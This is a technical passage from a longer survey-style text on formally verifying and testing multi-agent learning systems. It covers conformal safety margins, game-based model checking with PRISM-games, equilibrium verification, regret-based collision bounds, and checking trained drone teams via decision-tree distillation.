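The results from individual rounds show why a guarantee at the fixed point is not enough for learning on a real street. In the two-vehicle test, the collision rate started at 42.5% with no margin, fell to 0% in the next round, rose to 6.5% after an update that used fresh data, and then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. Such a rise is acceptable in a simulator, provided that the simulated co-players react as the real ones would.

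With three vehicles, the method stopped after four rounds because the margins had almost stopped changing. When Binny and Dixit let it continue without retraining the predictor, the margins began to change again. They concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The margins oscillated more strongly when each round moved them further. Vehicles that each adjust their margin to the others' movements are learning jointly, so they can move away from an equilibrium, as the two learners in the last section did when they spiralled outwards.

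### Margins for a whole team

The robots in a team affect one another's errors, so their scores from a single mission are not independent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) therefore calculates one score per mission for each type of robot. For example, if at least four of a mission's five robots must keep their errors within the margin, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. Three hundred missions give 300 data points, however many robots take part. The guarantee applies to the required number of robots together, which also avoids the weakness in the quadcopter experiment.

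The robots calculate these scores and the new margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. As in the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, each new margin must be at least the measured value plus a sensitivity constant times the size of the change. But a change in any robot type's margin can affect every type's errors, so the size of the change is measured across all the margins. If no set of margins meets the requirement, the robots return to their safe starting margins.

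In one of three simulated tasks, six drones carried a load together. Cherenson and Panagou used the equations of the controllers and the load to derive sensitivity constants of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. They compared pairs of simulations that differed only in their margins, and every observed change was within the limits set by these constants. Both margins started at 1.5 newtons. After five rounds, the light drones' margin had fallen to 0.159 and the heavy drones' margin only to 1.481. Coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%, so both margins were larger than necessary.

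For the other two tasks, flying in formation past obstacles and tracking a moving target, the constants were simply set at values from 1.6 to 11.6. Such high values make the updates very cautious. With a single margin and a constant of 9.4, each round would close less than a tenth of the gap between the current margin and a smaller measured value. The margin could never increase, and any measured value above it would reset the team to its starting margins.

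When Cherenson and Panagou removed this caution from the formation task by setting the constants to zero, coverage fell below the 90% target, and fewer robots avoided the obstacles after the first update. Coverage for the drones also fell below the target when each one calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins.

The sensitivity constants in the load-carrying task are reliable because the engineers wrote every robot's controller and so know how each robot will react. Such a team therefore has little interaction-induced uncertainty to begin with. Constants are much harder to justify for pedestrians or for robots from another manufacturer.

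### Whether a learning co-player can meet the assumptions

The methods that give a guarantee in every round depend on three main assumptions. Co-players must react smoothly, so that a small change in the agent's policy causes only a small change in their behaviour. The engineer must know a limit on how strongly they react. There must also be a safe policy to start from.

A co-player that switches between conventions reacts abruptly. Suppose B learns to give the best response to A at the crossing. B then waits if A's probability of going, p, is above 1/12 (about 0.083) and goes if p is below it. When the engineer lowers p from 0.09 to 0.08, B changes from always waiting to always going, and the collision risk rises from 0% to 8%. No finite sensitivity constant bounds this reaction, because an arbitrarily small change in p across 1/12 has the same effect on B.

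A co-player that explores more reacts more smoothly. Let T be the exploration rate from the Q-learning model in the last section, where a high T makes choices nearly random. Once B has settled, a small rise in p reduces B's probability of going by at most 3/T times as much. At T = 0.1 this factor is 30, so making A one percentage point less likely to go could make B up to 30 points more likely to go. At T = 3 the factor is only 1, but two robots that both explored this much would collide in about 9% of encounters.

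Even when a finite constant exists, it may be too large to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a general formula for β, but note that it grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. For their simulated pedestrian, over 50 steps and with the car at least 0.8 away, the formula gives about 190. A change of 0.01 in the car's velocity would require an extra margin of 1.9, more than twice the method's final margin. The constant would be larger if the car could get closer, because the pedestrian moves directly away from the car, and when the two almost touch, a tiny shift in the car's position can reverse the pedestrian's direction.

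Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the constants from data. The engineer tries a range of margins, records how the co-players behave with each one, and uses the steepest change between any two as the estimate. Under certain conditions, this gives an upper limit that holds with a known level of confidence. But the engineer must either run policies with small margins before knowing they are safe or have a simulator that already reproduces the co-players' reactions. An estimate made before B retrains may also be wrong afterwards.

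An engineer can often get a safe starting policy for a car on an open road by choosing a very large margin. In a three-metre corridor, an 8-metre margin leaves the robot with no route, and the guarantee applies only if the planner finds a route. At the crossing, A's only safe starting policy is never to go. B will then learn to go every time, and A's logs will contain no data on how B would respond if A started going.

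Learning by the other agents causes another problem that smoothness cannot solve. In the experiments by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian and the other quadcopters reacted to the agent by fixed rules, so their behaviour changed between rounds only because the agent's did. A co-player that learns from every encounter would change its rule during the 1,000 runs of a single round. Early and late runs would then not be exchangeable, so even the margin for the current policy would lose its guarantee.

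These methods are therefore best suited to unfamiliar partners whose policies are fixed but react to what the agent does. They could also cover co-players that update rarely, if the engineer replaced the old margin at each update with a starting margin that was safe for the new policies too. The engineer would need to know when each update happens and have enough encounters between updates to measure a new margin.

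For a co-player with several conventions, the engineer could keep the agent's policy well away from any point where the convention might switch. As long as A goes with a probability of at least 0.2, the best-responding B always waits, and small changes to A's policy have no effect on B. But the switching point of 1/12 depends on B's rewards, which the engineer may not know. Without knowing the switching point, the engineer has to allow for B following either convention. A can then never go, as before, unless there is another reason to rule out part of B's behaviour, such as a collision penalty in B's reward.

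## Modelling the other agents as opponents or as rational players

A collision penalty in B's reward helps A's engineer only if B acts to avoid the penalty. An engineer who doubts that B will do so can assume instead that B might take any available action. Assuming either that B follows its reward or that it might do anything replaces the fixed environment of classical verification with a game. The engineer then specifies B's possible actions or its reward instead of its policy.

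### Guarantees against any co-player

A leading tool for such proofs is PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. It takes a finite Markov game, which verification researchers call a concurrent stochastic game, and a property in a logic called rPATL. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that rPATL combines a logic about what groups of players can achieve with logics about probability. A typical property is

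⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F goal],

where F means "eventually". It is true if A has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other players do. Since they might all work against A, the tool can treat them as a single opponent.

As in the orchard game, the tool gives each state a value and repeatedly updates it. At each state it builds a table with a row for each of A's actions and a column for each of the opponent's, and fills each cell with the expected value of the next state. It then uses linear programming to find the random mixture of rows that does best against the worst column.

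At the crossing, the table for "no collision" has 0 where both robots go and 1 everywhere else. Robot A can guarantee a 1 only by never going. If both robots are this cautious, they again wait forever and earn 0.

The answer changes if the engineer asks for the highest guaranteed reward. A's best strategy is to go with probability 1/12. This earns 1/12 on average if B waits, and 1/12 × (−10) + 11/12 × 1 = 1/12 if B goes. A therefore gets 1/12 whatever B does, whereas always waiting guarantees only 0. With this strategy, the robots collide in one encounter out of 12 if B always goes. Both robots therefore keep waiting because the engineer combines the demand for zero collisions with the worst-case assumption.

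### Opponents in an uncertain environment

An opponent can also represent what the engineer doesn't know about the environment. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets the engineer give each transition probability as a range, and adds a player called nature that picks the worst values in those ranges. Suppose that when A chooses to wait, there is a 1% to 3% chance that its brakes fail and it rolls into the crossing. Nature picks 3%, B goes, and A can guarantee at most a 0.97 probability of avoiding a collision.

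In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, nature plays on the side of A's opponent. He and Parker proved that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players, so the tool can find nature's choices first and then solve an ordinary table. On their benchmarks, using ranges never more than doubled the running time. They solved games with over 2 million states within two hours, and the time seemed to depend more on the number of actions than on the number of states. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells can have up to 10²⁰ joint positions, which is still far too many for the tool to handle.

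Reinforcement learning researchers study closely related models called robust Markov games. Each player in such a game judges a joint policy by its worst-case return over a set of transition probabilities close to the estimated ones (Wang, 2026, *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Most of the work Wang reviews deals with errors in the model of the environment, though one cited method deals with changes in the other agents' policies.

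An engineer could try to cover co-players with the same tools by treating B as part of A's induced environment and giving the resulting probabilities as ranges. This is more pessimistic than the game itself because the standard model lets nature choose the probabilities separately for each of A's actions, as if B could see A's choice before making its own. If B's behaviour is unrestricted, nature makes B copy A's action, go or wait, so the best reward A can guarantee falls from 1/12 to 0.

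### Narrowing what the co-player may do

Worst-case guarantees become more useful once the engineer can rule out some of B's policies. For example, if B goes with probability at most 0.02, the limit used earlier, A can go every time and still expect a reward of at least 1 − 11 × 0.02 = 0.78.

A restriction can also depend on past actions. Suppose B never goes in two encounters in a row. With a state variable that records B's last action, the tool can prove that A may safely go in the encounter after B goes. But if each robot goes only in the encounter after the other has gone, neither ever goes first, so someone still has to decide which robot starts.

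The engineer also needs a reason to believe that B will respect the restriction. B's manufacturer might promise this, which is the idea behind contracts. Without a promise, the engineer can work out from B's goals which policies would make sense for B.

### Checking what rational agents would do

Rational verification checks a property only for behaviour that could arise if the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) describes this as a counterpart of model checking that also takes the agents' preferences into account. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that takes a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a claim in temporal logic, and checks whether the claim holds in some Nash equilibrium or in every one.

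The crossing has three equilibria: the two conventions, and a third in which each robot goes with probability 1/12, which makes going and waiting equally good for the other.

| Equilibrium | A goes | B goes | Collision risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has priority | always | never | 0 | 1 |
| B has priority | never | always | 0 | 1 |
| Both choose at random | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/144 | 1/12 |

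"No collision" is therefore true in some equilibria but not all, because the robots that choose at random sometimes collide. A weaker requirement, a collision risk of at most 1% per encounter, holds in all three equilibria. The answer also depends on which strategies the tool covers. EVE's agents do not randomise, so EVE would find only the first two equilibria and confirm that neither has collisions. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, extends the approach to systems that involve chance.

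PRISM-games can also find an equilibrium with the highest total reward, using an extension of rPATL introduced in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018). At the crossing, this excludes the random equilibrium, but the other two have equal totals. An engineer who controls both robots can accept whichever one the tool returns and install its two strategies, one on each robot.

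If the environment is uncertain, He and Parker require a joint strategy to remain an equilibrium for every allowed set of probabilities. Such a strategy may not exist, even if each possible version of the game has an equilibrium. Suppose the expected cost of a collision at the crossing is between 8 and 12. The two priority equilibria remain equilibria over this whole range, but the random one does not, because the probability of going that keeps the robots indifferent is 1/10 at a cost of 8 and 1/14 at a cost of 12. "No collision" now holds in every exact equilibrium, but only because the engineer knows less about the cost. Two robots that each go about one time in 12 are still close to an equilibrium, and they sometimes collide.

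### The cost of checking equilibria

Computing equilibria takes much longer than computing worst cases. When the players had separate goals, the largest games that He and Parker solved within two hours had 0.4 million states. For a robot-coordination model with 20,450 states, adding uncertainty of one percentage point to the transition probabilities raised the running time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. The computation is slow partly because the tool lists all the equilibria of the table at each state, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

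For goals in linear temporal logic, ordinary model checking needs only polynomial memory. Checking whether a claim holds in some equilibrium, or in every equilibrium, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as fast as 2^(2ⁿ) for an input of size n. The equilibrium check also has to model the other agents as opponents, because finding out whether an agent would gain by abandoning its strategy requires working out what it could still achieve if all the others turned against it.

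Simpler goals make the problem easier. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) considers a controller that must meet a requirement against every rational response from the other agents. If those agents want a high long-run average payoff, the problem is coNP-complete, which is hard but far below 2EXPTIME. The method can also check a whole set of controller strategies at once, which could help an engineer who knows only roughly what a learner will do.

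Even confirming that a given joint strategy is an equilibrium can be hard. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) shows that a tool can check this condition with a polynomial amount of memory, because the work splits into independent parts. Checking for a Nash equilibrium in the same games is EXPTIME-complete, even though Nash equilibrium is a less strict condition.

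Brice (2026) notes in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that in games with chance and random strategies, it is undecidable whether some equilibrium gives the players payoffs within chosen limits. The problem becomes NP-complete if every player judges a strategy only by its worst possible outcome. Such caution would also make the crossing safer, because a robot would never go if there were any chance of meeting the other. Only the two priority equilibria would remain.

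### Why a property can pass and the robots still collide

At the crossing, the collision risk is at most 1% in every equilibrium, but when robots from teams with opposite conventions meet, they can still collide every time. Checking every equilibrium covers only teams whose robots have all settled on the same one.

Checking every equilibrium can also be too strict. Suppose the two robots meet indefinitely and care about their long-run average reward. They could follow a schedule in which they deliberately collide once in every 20 encounters and cross properly in the other 19, for an average of 0.45. If either robot departs from the schedule, both switch permanently to the random equilibrium, which averages 1/12. A robot that avoids one collision gains 11 points once but loses about 0.37 in every later encounter, so neither robot benefits from departing. The schedule is absurd and a learner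 is unlikely to find it, but because it is an equilibrium, "no collisions" fails. The same is true of any similar schedule with fewer than one collision in every 12 encounters.

A property can also pass because there is no equilibrium to check. Brice calls this "the temptation of chaos". In his example, a controller gives a co-player a better payoff the longer the co-player delays a certain move, provided that it eventually makes the move. The co-player has no best response, since waiting one step longer is always better. Any claim about its rational responses is therefore vacuously true, including the claim that they keep the system safe. Brice proposes finding the smallest ε for which the game has an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and checking the property in all equilibria for that ε.

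*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) addresses two-player games that have unknown transition probabilities and may have no equilibrium. Its algorithm plays the game repeatedly and, with high probability, either returns an approximate equilibrium or correctly reports that no exact equilibrium exists among strategies that depend only on the current state. One learner has to control both players while learning, so the method suits an engineer with a simulator better than robots that learn separately.

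The most serious objection to modelling the other agents as rational players is that agents that learn separately may never reach an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested 1,024 pairs of pricing programs, and a proof about equilibria would have covered only one of them. Worst-case analysis would have covered every pair, but its guarantee would probably have been too weak to be useful.

### Correlated equilibrium and learners with low regret

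Other definitions of rational behaviour are easier for learners to satisfy. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator sends each player a private recommendation, and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light at the crossing could give A and B priority half the time each. A robot with a green light knows the other has a red one, so both do best to obey. They never collide, and they earn the full reward of 1. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) brought this idea into formal verification, and PRISM-games supports it.

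A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player would gain by ignoring the recommendations and always taking one fixed action. This weaker condition makes the idea useful for learners that have no mediator. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned per encounter by always taking its best single action, if the others had still acted as they did. Wang explains that if every player's regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The players' policies need not converge.

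At the crossing, this leads to a limit on collisions. Let a and b be the shares of encounters in which A and B go, and c the share in which they collide. The average reward is then (a − c) + (b − c) − 10c, or a + b − 12c. If A had always waited, it would have earned b. If A's regret is at most r, then

a + b − 12c ≥ b − r, so 12c ≤ a + r.

In the same way, B's regret gives 12c ≤ b + r. At least one robot goes in a share a + b − c of the encounters, which cannot exceed 1. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives 24c ≤ 1 + c + 2r, or

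c ≤ (1 + 2r)/23.

As regret shrinks to zero, the robots collide in at most one encounter out of 23, or 4.3%, even if they never stop changing their policies. If only A has low regret, the first inequality still gives c ≤ (1 + r)/12, or about 8.3% when r is near zero, whatever B does. A's engineer can derive this bound from A's learning algorithm without knowing B's policy or rewards. Unlike a rule of never going, the algorithm lets A take advantage of a B that usually waits.

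These rates are far too high for real robots. A larger collision penalty lowers them. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit for two learners with no regret is one collision in 2,003 encounters. But regret usually grows in proportion to the penalty, so the robots need more encounters before it becomes small enough, and they may collide often in the meantime. The limit also covers only the average over the whole record, so it cannot establish a property such as "no collision within the next 200 steps".

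In games with many states, the main difficulty used to be the number of joint actions. Wang gives an algorithm for learning a coarse correlated equilibrium that allows for errors in the transition probabilities. The number of samples it needs depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, not on the number of joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, these numbers are 5 and nearly 10 million. However, the number of samples grows faster than in the earlier bound as the target error shrinks. If the task lasts 10 steps, rewards are at most 1 per step, and up to half the probability in each transition may be wrong, the new bound is lower than the earlier one only for target errors above about 0.02, ignoring logarithmic factors.

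The algorithm requires a simulator that can sample the outcome of any joint action in any state. It returns a joint policy in which the agents' choices may be correlated, so deployed agents need a shared signal, like the traffic light, to follow it. The regret argument also applies to learners without such a signal, but only if their algorithms guarantee low regret. Multiplicative weights guarantees this in games like the crossing, but the neural networks in most current multi-agent systems generally do not.

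## Checking a trained team whose policies no longer change

Neural networks rarely come with a guarantee about how they learn, but an engineer can switch learning off before deployment. Classical tools can then, in principle, check the team, as long as the engineer knows the game and has every agent's policy.

The number of joint states remains an obstacle. A drone on a 20-by-20 grid can be in any of 400 cells, so five drones have 400⁵, or about 10¹³, joint positions, and seven have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion positions per second would need about three hours for five drones and 52 years for seven. The drones' velocities, messages and memories multiply the number of joint states further.

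### Building only the states that the team reaches

A fixed policy never takes most of the actions available to it, so the team may never reach most of the game's states. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) uses this to shrink the model for games in which agents take turns. The program starts with the initial state and gets the action chosen by the agent whose turn it is. It adds the states that this action can lead to, then repeats the process for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a Markov chain, which Storm, the tool from the orchard example, can analyse.

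In one test game, each agent repeatedly chooses between a riskier and a safer option and tries to avoid elimination. The largest complete model that fitted in memory covered 23 agents and had 100,663,296 states. A model of only the states that a trained team of 100 agents could reach had only 100 states. This is an easy case, since a model with one state per agent can represent little more than the turn passing from one agent to the next.

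The saving is smaller in games with more chance events, because fixing the policies removes the agents' choices but not the game's randomness. Gross also trained two agents to fight a battle based on the game Pokémon, where attacks can miss and the damage varies. For the end of a battle, with 20 hit points and one healing potion left, the reachable model had 6,720 states and the check took under seven minutes. The complete model ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. For a whole battle from 100 hit points, even the reachable model was too large to check within 24 hours.

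When the check finishes, it gives an exact probability for that particular team. For three agents collecting coins on a 4-by-4 grid, the probability of a collision was 36%. This policy was clearly unsafe, but Gross was not trying to train good ones.

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl et al., 2023) applies the same idea to agents that act simultaneously. In each state, the program computes what every agent observes, runs each policy to get an action and combines the actions into a joint action. The model can also include an attacker that adds small errors to the observations and a filter meant to remove them, because both follow fixed rules.

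Both methods assume that a randomized policy always takes its most likely action, which can hide a danger completely. For example, if each robot at the crossing goes with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits, the robots collide in 16% of encounters. In the model both always wait, so the calculated collision risk is zero. The result is valid only if the engineer also removes the randomness from the robots.

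### Describing many states with constraints

Listing states is impossible when positions vary continuously or an agent's memory consists of real numbers. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes such systems with constraints instead. Each agent's network takes an observation and the agent's current memory, and returns an action and an updated memory. The environment may respond to the joint action in several ways. To check a property at step t, the tool writes out the constraints for t steps, links each step to the next, and uses a solver to search for a run that violates the property. If no such run exists, the property holds for every allowed starting state and every possible response of the environment.

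The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of on-off patterns of the ReLU units grows exponentially. Four agents with 16 units each have 576 on-off settings over nine steps, so there are up to 2⁵⁷⁶ patterns.

Bound propagation is much faster, but memory makes its errors build up. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output feeds back into its next calculation. For inputs between 0 and 1, the true output is always 0. Simple bounds put it between 0 and 1 after one step, between 0 and 2 after two, and between 0 and 3 after three, because each step adds its own error to the error already in memory. These bounds therefore prove that the output is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. Hosseini and colleagues first try to prove the property with bounds. If that fails, they use the bounds to settle as many units as possible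 before running the exact solver.

They prove that this approach can in principle decide any property about a fixed number of steps. Properties without a time limit, such as "no collision ever", are undecidable in general, though two kinds of search sometimes settle them. The tool can look for an inductive invariant, as in the trolley example, to prove that something always holds. It can also look for a run that returns exactly to an earlier state, including the agents' memories, without having reached the goal. The system can repeat that loop forever, so the goal is not guaranteed. Either search may end without an answer.

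Using the invariant search, the tool proved within 12 seconds that one controller keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. For another controller with the same number of units in a different arrangement, it exceeded its limit of 10,000 seconds on some of the same questions, so the size of a network is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

With several agents, Hosseini and colleagues checked only runs of up to nine steps, using teams of two and four agents that had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, but not whether agents collide. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and nine steps is very short compared with the 200 steps of a typical drone mission. However, the result covers every starting position in a continuous square, which no number of simulations can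 do.

### Teams of any size

Sometimes the engineer doesn't know how many agents there will be. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) shows how to check teams with any number of identical agents. Each agent uses a neural network to assess its situation and an ordinary program to determine which actions are allowed.

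If a property is about two agents, the tool models those two exactly and adds one abstract agent that stands for all the others. The abstract agent records which individual states at least one of the others is in, but not how many are in each. The counts aren't needed because agents in these systems react only to which actions occurred, not to how many agents took them. If the property must hold in every possible run, checking the two agents alone and checking them with the abstract agent is enough to settle it for all team sizes.

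Some properties hold only in teams above a certain size. Kouvaros and colleagues call a number an emergence threshold if the property holds for every team with at least that many agents. Their example is a colony in which each agent starts with 3 points of health and can have at most 4. In each round, an agent that guards loses 2 points, and one that rests gains 1 point if another agent guards. If no agent guards, every agent loses 3 points. An agent with no points left dies.

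With n agents and one guard, the colony's total health changes by −2 + (n − 1), or n − 3, per round, ignoring the upper limit of 4. Two agents therefore lose a point between them each round, and both can survive two rounds but not three. Three agents can break even by taking turns:

| Round | Guard | A's health | B's health | C's health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
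| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After round 5 the colony is in the same state as after round 2, so the rota can continue forever. The tool's results agree with this arithmetic. For the property that two given agents can both be alive at the end, it found a threshold of two agents for two rounds and three agents for three, four and five rounds.

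The threshold only shows that survival is possible. The network determines whether an agent is willing to guard, but a willing agent may still rest. Kouvaros and colleagues checked whether the agents survive in every possible run and found that they can die after a single round, since all of them might rest at once and lose their 3 points. This can happen even in a colony above the threshold.

The abstraction avoids a steep increase in checking time. A direct check of four rounds took half a second with three agents but did not finish within an hour with six. But the abstraction works only when it doesn't matter how many agents take each action. If three robots meet at a crossing, the set of actions is "Go and Wait" whether one robot goes or two do, so a robot's next state in the model cannot depend on whether another robot hit it. The agents must also be copies of one another, which excludes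 partners from another supplier.

### Replacing networks with decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of simple questions, such as whether the nearest target is less than three cells away. Trees are much easier to translate into a model checker's language than neural networks. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained teams of drones to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. At each step, a drone can move or stay, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. The verification has four stages:

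1. The researchers turn each drone's observations into 50 features, such as its distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range.
2. They train a tree for each drone to copy its network's decisions, using 100,000 examples. This step is called distillation.
3. A program translates the trees into a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. To allow for errors in the copying, the model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one.
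4. PRISM checks for collisions between two drones at a time. The other drones still influence those two, so the model includes them as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.

For a team of five, the trees' actions matched the networks' in 97.9% of test cases. Trees trained on the raw observations matched in only 78.2%, so most of the improvement came from features that people had designed for this task. Two other teams used continuous signals instead of the 128 fixed messages. They did the task about as well, but their trees matched the networks in only about 85% of cases, and verification took roughly three times as long. Before training a team that will be verified, an engineer may therefore want to restrict how its members communicate.

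Checking the drones in pairs keeps the models small. Two drones could have 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combined states, but PRISM reached only about 160,000 of them. The probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs. In a team of seven, the 21 pairs had collision probabilities between 0.008% and 0.042% per episode, which add up to an upper bound of 0.41% for the team. Simulation gave an estimate of 0.38%. The check took 3 hours and 46 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for five drones.

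The team of five met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. Its calculated collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. It was required to capture all three targets at least 50% of the time but managed only 43.8%, and it also failed a requirement about dividing up roles.

### How much the trees prove about the networks

Each tree matches its network on 97.9% of decisions. Over 200 steps, a tree therefore disagrees with its network about four times, and the five trees together disagree with their networks about 21 times. As a result, the two versions of the team will follow different paths in almost every episode.

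Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound for this, with the same form as the earlier bound Hε on how fast a certificate goes out of date. The networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus 200 × 0.021, or 420 percentage points. As they acknowledge, this bound is uninformative. For it to keep even a single drone's contribution within the 1% limit, the drone's tree would have to match its network in at least 99.9965% of decisions.

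They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. The gap was larger for the probability of capturing all three targets, at 48.2% compared with 43.8%. This is probably because only 7% of the disagreements happened within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a collision, while 68% happened in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range.

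The simulation is the stronger evidence about collisions because it puts the networks' collision rate below about 0.3%, even allowing for its margin of error of 0.09 points, without using the trees. An engineer can still use the trees to find out why a drone takes a risky action, by reading off the questions that lead to it. The engineer can also change the drones' starting positions in the PRISM model and check again without new trees, although the trees may be less accurate in situations that were rare in their training data.

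### An error in the error bound

Farooq and Iqbal's collision bound for seven drones could exceed the 1% safety threshold if every pair's estimate were wrong. They put the error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, which adds up to 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They say this leaves the total "well below the 1% safety threshold", but adding it to the calculated 0.41% gives 2.09%. Even for the team of five, the ten pairs would add 0.8 points to 0.3%, for a total of 1.1%, which is also above the threshold.

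The figure of 0.08 seems to be used in two senses. It is first the change in the whole team's result when the researchers halved the number of simulated episodes used to model the surrounding drones. It is implausibly large as an error for a single pair, since it is about twice the highest collision probability of any pair. If it applies to the whole team, the total for seven drones is about 0.49%, safely below the limit.

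That would correct the arithmetic, but it would not justify the claim to cover the worst case, because halving the data once shows only how much an estimate moved, which may differ from its actual error. To stay within 1% for seven drones, the researchers would have to show that the average error per pair is below (1 − 0.41)/21, or about 0.028 percentage points. They suggest a sounder method: giving PRISM a range for each estimated probability instead of a single value. They expect this to raise the bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, but they have not yet done it. This method also would not account for the differences between the trees and the networks.

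The sum over pairs also becomes less useful as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a collision probability of 0.03%, the bound is 1.35%. The team would fail the check even if its real collision rate were below 1%.

### What complexity theory says about combining agents

Farooq and Iqbal checked pairs because the computation needed to check a whole team grows so quickly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verification for agents based on large language models, describes checking a team as a different kind of problem from checking one agent, as well as a larger one. For a single agent, standard model checking takes time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. For several agents running together, when the input describes each agent separately, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with a polynomial amount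 of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time.

Questions about what a group of agents could achieve, which researchers express in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), are harder still. If every agent sees the full state, checking an ATL property takes polynomial time in the size of the game graph, though that graph already lists every joint state. Checking a property in the more expressive ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete, like the equilibrium checks in the previous section. If agents cannot see each other's internal state but remember everything they have observed, checking even ATL properties is undecidable. Dantas and colleagues consider this combination of limited observation and full memory the realistic case for language-model agents.

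This last result does not apply to a frozen team with finitely many states. The undecidable question is whether the agents have some strategy that achieves a goal, but a frozen team's strategies are already fixed. The engineer only has to check what those strategies do, which is possible but takes a lot of computation.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, of which two verified systems with several agents. Both represented the whole system as a single automaton and did not analyse what the agents could do separately. This simplification is reasonable when the agents' policies are fixed, provided the automaton includes every way the agents can affect one another. One of the two studies treated its language model as a component that might return anything. A proof under this assumption holds whatever the model has learned, so it cannot rely on any good behaviour the model has learned.

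### What a clean series of tests shows

Simulation avoids the explosion of joint states because each run follows only one path. If a team fails with probability p per run, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and n is 3,000. An engineer who sees no failure in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents or the size of their networks.

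The upper limit on the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of clean runs, so getting it below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At one second per run, that is about 35 days of simulation.

The result also covers only the starting states that the engineer sampled. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones at random over the whole grid. The probability that all five start in one particular 5-by-5 corner is (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million, so 3,000 runs would almost certainly not include it. If the real drones all take off from a depot in that corner, the tests provide almost no evidence about how they will behave. Even for the sampled distribution, the limit applies only to the average failure rate across starting states. A team that always fails from one starting state in 2,000 has a failure rate of 0.05% and about a 22% chance of passing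 all 3,000 tests.

### Looking for failures where the agents disagree

Random tests are a slow way to find rare failures, so engineers want to know in advance which starting states are risky. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) introduced DisQ, a method for identifying these states when agents are trained by Q-learning with a shared reward. Each agent's network estimates the total reward expected from a state if that agent takes its best action. Since the reward is shared, the estimates should roughly agree. If one network estimates 100 and another estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong, and the agents may be about to act on incompatible plans.

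DisQ adds up the differences between the agents' highest estimates over all pairs:

D(s) = Σᵢ<ⱼ |maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, a)|,

where oᵢ is what agent i observes in state s. The engineer first calculates D for 25 starting states and sets a threshold that about 10% of states exceed. After that, the engineer runs a test only if its starting state is above the threshold. The decision requires one calculation per network and no simulation.

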